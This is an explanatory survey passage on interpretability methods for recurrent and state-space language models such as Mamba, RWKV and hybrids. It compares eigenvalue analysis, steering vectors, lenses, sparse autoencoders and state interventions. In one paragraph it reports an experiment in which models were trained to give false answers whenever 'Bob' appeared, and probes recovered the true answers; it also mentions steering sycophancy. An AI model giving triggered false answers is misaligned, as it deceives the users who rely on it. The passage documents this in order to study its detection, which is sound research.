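For example, let layer 1 hold a flag $u$ that marks a recent "not", and let layer 2 keep the tally $s$ of good minus bad words:

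$$u_t = 0.8\,u_{t-1} + n_t, \qquad s_t = s_{t-1} + (1 - 2u_t)\,v_t$$

Here $n_t$ is 1 for "not" and 0 otherwise, and $v_t$ is the value of the word. For a good word, the Jacobian has 0.8 and 1 on the diagonal and −1.6 in the lower corner. If layer 2 didn't use the flag, the corner entry would be 0. The eigenvalues are 0.8 and 1 in both cases, so they don't show whether a model handles negation.

Searching for fixed points isn't much more useful. If a model whose eigenvalues all stay below 1 receives the same token repeatedly, layer 1 settles at a single state, whatever state it started from. Layer 2 then receives a constant input and settles too, and so on up the stack. Each token therefore has exactly one fixed point, with no saddles or alternative memories like those in the flip-flop network. The information the model stores about a text fades, and how long it lasts depends on the gates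 at all later tokens.

Eigenvalues can still show what a model can't do. In a parity task, a model must determine whether a string contains an even or odd number of 1s. One number can keep track of the answer if its sign flips at every 1, which requires an eigenvalue of −1. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) summarises a proof that linear recurrent networks with finite precision and only positive eigenvalues can't solve parity. Mamba-2 meets the eigenvalue condition because its factor $e^{-\Delta_t}$ is always positive.

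The triangular structure breaks down when the model generates text, because each token it produces becomes layer 1's next input. Suppose the tally in the example fed back into the flag, adding $0.5\,s_{t-1}$ to $u_t$. The Jacobian for a bad word ($v_t = -1$) would then be

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.5 \\ 1.6 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues are about 2.48 and 0.32, so a small displacement would grow if this update repeated, although neither layer amplifies anything on its own. But a real model feeds back one discrete token. A small change in the state usually leaves that token the same and occasionally changes it, so the derivative is zero or undefined. Feeding back a weighted mixture of tokens would make the derivative well defined, but only for a modified model.

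### Tools borrowed from transformers

Researchers have mostly analysed recurrent language models with methods from work on transformers. Both kinds of model have a residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer reads and then adds to. A tool that works on this stream doesn't depend on how the layers combine information from different tokens.

In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tested three such tools on models of up to 7 billion parameters. The first, contrastive activation addition, averages the difference in activations between answers that show a behaviour and answers that don't, then adds a multiple of this average, called a "steering vector", to the model's activations as it runs. This changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba 2.8B and at most 0.2 in a transformer of similar size. Some behaviours, such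 as sycophancy, hardly changed in either model.

The tuned lens learns a linear map for each layer that turns that layer's activations into a prediction of the next token. As in transformers, the predictions improved steadily from layer to layer. Paulo and his co-authors also trained models to give false answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared. Linear classifiers trained on prompts about "Alice" could still recover the correct answers for prompts about "Bob".

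Paulo and colleagues changed the recurrent state directly in only one experiment, "state steering". They computed the same average difference for the state and added it once, just before the model's response. This was enough to make RWKV 7B write a story about dogs in French. Steering both the state and the residual stream had less effect than the sum of their separate effects, perhaps because changes to the stream also reach the state through $B_t x_t$. The steering results come from interventions, whereas the lens and the classifiers only show what an analyst can read out.

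In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) looked for places where Mamba forces too much information through too few activations. They identified layer 20 of 24 as a bottleneck in Mamba-130M. They set each of its most variable "activation subspaces" to zero, one at a time, to see how much worse the model's predictions became. Multiplying 435 subspaces by 5 and another 155 by 2 reportedly improved performance by an average of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks.

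This interpretation has several problems. The model had 768 subspaces, which matches the width of the vector passed between its layers, so each subspace seems to be one entry of that vector rather than part of the much larger recurrent state. Amplifying 590 of the 768 entries also isn't very targeted. The largest gain for Mamba was supposedly 17.5%, on IFEval, a test of following instructions. But in a separate comparison of steering targets, IFEval accuracy was 72.5% both without steering and with the recommended steering.

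On the long-context benchmark RULER, the average gain was 5.8 points for the model with 130 million parameters, 1.9 for the one with 1.4 billion and 1.7 for the one with 2.8 billion, though the larger models had less room to improve. Sunku Mohan and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not generalise to very large models. Even a reliable gain would show only that these activations affect performance and would not show what they represent.

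In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026), Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues compared sparse autoencoder features from the residual streams of Mamba-130m and the transformer Pythia-70m. For each Mamba feature, they found the Pythia feature with the greatest overlap over 10 million tokens. They measured overlap as the number of tokens on which both features were active, divided by the number on which at least one was. They called a Mamba feature "aligned" if its best overlap exceeded 0.35, and 99.98% of Mamba's features met this threshold.

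But the highest overlap was only 0.41, and Nagaraj and colleagues didn't measure what unrelated features would score. If a Mamba feature is active on every token, its overlap with a Pythia feature equals the share of tokens on which the Pythia feature is active. One Pythia feature active on 41% of tokens would therefore give every always-active Mamba feature a score of 0.41. This might explain why almost all the scores fell within a narrow range. Nagaraj and colleagues also didn't examine the recurrent state or report an intervention, so the study provides little evidence about either model's mechanism.

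### Reading concepts from the recurrent state

Wang and Reid examined both the residual stream and the recurrent state, in Mamba models of 1.5 to 2.8 billion parameters and a 30-billion-parameter hybrid, Nemotron 3.5. Their main tool, the Jacobian lens, doesn't involve eigenvalues. For the state $s_t$ of one layer, it computes

$$J^{s} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial Z}{\partial s_t}\right]$$

where $Z$ is the sum of the final layer's activations over the text. They averaged this derivative over 1,000 prompts. Multiplying a state by $J^s$ and applying the model's output layer gives a ranking of the words that the state makes more likely. The lens therefore includes effects that travel through higher layers, which the eigenvalues of the joint Jacobian omit.

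Given a question about what lies across the northern border of the US state that contains the Space Needle, Mamba-2 correctly answered "Canada". In one layer's recurrent state, "Seattle" ranked first from the end of the word "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, "Seattle" dropped out of the top 100 at every layer partway through the prompt and returned only at the last token. On arithmetic questions with known intermediate results, the state lens scored 0.795 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.460 for the residual stream.

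The interventions gave mixed results. To replace concept $a$ with concept $b$, Wang and Reid moved each activation $x$ to

$$x + |x \cdot a|\,(b - a)$$

When they did this to the state and the residual stream together, the new concept entered Mamba-2's five most likely next words in 333 of 335 trials, and Nemotron's in all 621. These results confirm that the directions affect the models' outputs. Two-step questions, like the earlier Brazil-to-Mexico example, were harder. In Mamba-3, editing only the state produced the requested answer in 16 of 90 trials, and editing the residual stream as well produced it in none.

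How well a method could read the model's state didn't predict whether editing that state would work. In Mamba-2, the state lens outperformed the residual lens on all six types of task, but one kind of edit to the state produced the requested two-step answer in only one of 90 trials.

### Replacing what a token writes

Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, analysed individual updates to the state. In a Gated DeltaNet layer, each token updates the state by adding a matrix formed from one key and one value. Young trained a sparse autoencoder whose learned directions, called atoms, have the same form, so one atom can replace one update.

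The main test replaced a write with the most active atom and let the model continue. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, at 92.4% of 4,851 positions, the final prediction was closer to the original with the atom than with no write. A similar test on Mamba-2-370M gave 88.1%.

Young also derived a formula for how much an atom added at position $t_0$ changes the score of a word at a later position $t$:

$$\Delta \ell \approx \left(\prod_{s=t_0+1}^{t} \alpha_s\right)(w \cdot q_t)\,(v \cdot u)$$

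The vectors $w$ and $v$ are the two halves of the atom, $q_t$ is the query at the later position, and $u$ is the output vector for the word. The formula closely resembles the linear account of the sentiment LSTM, with the product of the gates in place of $\lambda^k$. Across eight atoms in the small Qwen model, it explained a median of 98% of the variance in the measured effects.

The method then failed on a larger model with 4 billion parameters. The atom beat deletion at only 48% of 600 positions, about chance, and the formula predicted worse than guessing the average effect. The typical similarity between the better-aligned atoms and the model's own writes also fell with size, from 0.262 at 0.8 billion parameters to 0.152 at 4 billion and 0.085 at 27 billion.

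The autoencoder for the 4-billion-parameter model reconstructed the state more accurately than the one for the small model, so an analyst who checked only reconstruction would have concluded that the method scaled well. Young blames the training objective, which rewards recovering the state but not matching individual writes. The replacement test at this size covered only one head, so other heads might behave differently. In another layer, though, amplifying atoms active at sentence boundaries reduced line breaks by a third.

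PCA described the writes poorly even in the small model. Its leading component was almost perpendicular or somewhat opposed to each of the three atoms Young examined in detail. PCA is still useful for compression. *SPARE* (2026) describes storing each head's state in a fixed set of leading directions, which works because the states are close to low-rank.

### Why retrieval fails in Mamba

Mamba is worse than transformers at looking up details in a long text. The usual explanation is that its fixed-size state can't hold everything. Yarden and colleagues tested this by giving Mamba-2 models a name first and then a phonebook, so the models had to remember only one number. Accuracy still fell as the phonebook grew. Putting the word "target" in front of the right entry more than doubled the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on long phonebooks.

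The researchers trained linear classifiers on each layer's full state to find out whether the problem was storing the answer or retrieving it, using professions instead of phone numbers. Each classifier had about 21 million weights, enough to overfit badly, so they tested it on new examples. The answer was easier to read from the state, and appeared in earlier layers, when the entry carried the "target" label, so the model was storing the answer poorly without the label.

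They then intervened on the selection gates. Copying the ten digits' gate values from a labelled prompt to an unlabelled one raised accuracy almost to the labelled level, and copying them the other way lowered it to the unlabelled level. Scaling the same gates up gave nearly perfect accuracy, while scaling them down almost eliminated correct answers. So the state was large enough to hold the digits, and the gates could control what it stored.

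The gates had the wrong values because the necessary information arrived too late. With the label, a classifier could tell within one or two layers that an entry was relevant, but without it this took nearly ten. The gates reflected the entry's relevance only several layers after that, when some of the layers that should have stored the entry had already processed it. Replacing gates in progressively more layers showed that those in the early and middle layers mattered most for accuracy.

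In terms of the derivation above, $\Delta_t$ sets both the eigenvalues of $A_t$ and how strongly the model writes to its state. Changing $\Delta_t$ at ten tokens could decide whether the model answered correctly, so the eigenvalues clearly matter. But they had the wrong values because of how lower layers influence higher ones, which an analyst can't learn from the eigenvalues.

### Swapping memories in hybrids

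In a hybrid, the analyst also has to work out which information passes through the recurrent state and which through attention. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* describes combining the attention record of one text with the recurrent state of another, in hybrids with about 3 and 4 billion parameters. Each text contained a small dictionary and an instruction to answer in a particular language. In at least 99% of cases, the models took the dictionary value from the text that supplied the attention record and the language from the text that supplied the recurrent state.

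With only the attention record, the models could name the requested language but almost never answered in it. Ablations in *Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026) suggest a similar division. Removing attention did more damage to retrieving answers, and removing the recurrent layers did more to predicting ordinary text.

The recurrent state can still support some retrieval. Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, used stories in which, for example, the ball belongs to Alice, Alice is in the garden and Bob is in the kitchen. To locate the ball, the model must first determine that it needs Alice's location. The researchers replaced the memory of the recurrent layers after the last attention layer with memory from a story in which Alice and Bob had swapped places.

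In Nemotron-H, this multiplied the odds of "kitchen" over "garden" by 2.7 on average, and the odds rose in all 200 stories. Exchanging two places that were irrelevant to the question multiplied the odds by only 1.06. The effect appeared in four of seven hybrids. It was absent in the largest, which has 47 billion parameters, but size alone doesn't explain where it occurs, because it was also absent in a 12-billion-parameter model whose smaller, distilled version showed it.

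These findings seem to conflict with the earlier experiment, in which models couldn't look anything up using only their recurrent state. One explanation is that the studies measured different things. If "garden" starts out 20 times as likely as "kitchen", multiplying the odds of "kitchen" by 2.7 still leaves "garden" 7.4 times as likely, so the model's answer doesn't change. The studies also used different models, and resetting a memory puts the model in a condition it doesn't normally encounter. Kale and colleagues avoided that condition by inserting memories that the same model had produced from similar stories.

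A successful intervention on one set of heads doesn't rule out that other sets could produce the same effect. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) reports gate interventions in Mamba models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and concludes that one feature of Mamba-2's state has no unique causal location.

### Do these tools vindicate the classic methods?

The table compares the main studies. The last column gives the ratio of Kimi K3's parameter count to that of each study's largest model. Kimi K3 is used here as an example of a very large deployed model.

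| Study | What it examined | Did an intervention support the reading? | Largest model | Kimi K3 is larger by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and colleagues | Mostly residual stream | For steering only | 7 billion | 400 times |
| Sunku Mohan and colleagues | Apparently layer outputs | It changed performance, with inconsistent results | 2.8 billion | 1,000 times |
| Young | Writes to the state | At 0.8 billion parameters, but not at 4 billion | 27 billion | 100 times |
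| Wang and Reid | State and residual stream | For naming concepts, rarely for using them | 30 billion | 93 times |
| Nagaraj and colleagues | Residual stream | Not tested | 0.13 billion | 21,500 times |
| Kale and colleagues | State and residual stream | In four of seven hybrids | 47 billion | 60 times |
| Yarden and colleagues | State and gates | Yes | 8 billion | 350 times |

The ratios somewhat exaggerate the gap because Kimi K3 uses only a small share of its parameters for each token. But no study tested its explanation on a model close to that size, and the 27-billion-parameter result in the table concerns similarity, not replacement.

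The success of transformer tools is poor evidence for the classic methods, because many of these tools don't test those methods. For example, a steering vector in the residual stream can work whether the layers use attention or recurrence. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of AI models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that some transformer methods have transferred to Mamba and RWKV with varying success. But they say that earlier work on transformers has not addressed how recurrent states store and update information, or how to trace causal effects across updates.

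Parts of the classic approach survive. Young uses a formula to follow a small change through a linear update, much as Maheswaranathan and colleagues did for single words. Wang and Reid use a Jacobian, but average it over many texts instead of computing it at a fixed point. Yarden and colleagues explain a failure by how long a layer keeps information, which time constants were used to measure in the sentiment networks. The search for fixed points and the use of eigenvalues to summarise the whole network have largely disappeared.

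That seems justified when the model reads a given text, for the reasons in the derivation, but less clearly so when it generates text, because its output then influences its next input and the layers can form a loop. A model that gets stuck repeating a phrase may have entered something like a stable cycle. The classic methods might help explain this if researchers can adapt them to a loop that passes through discrete tokens.
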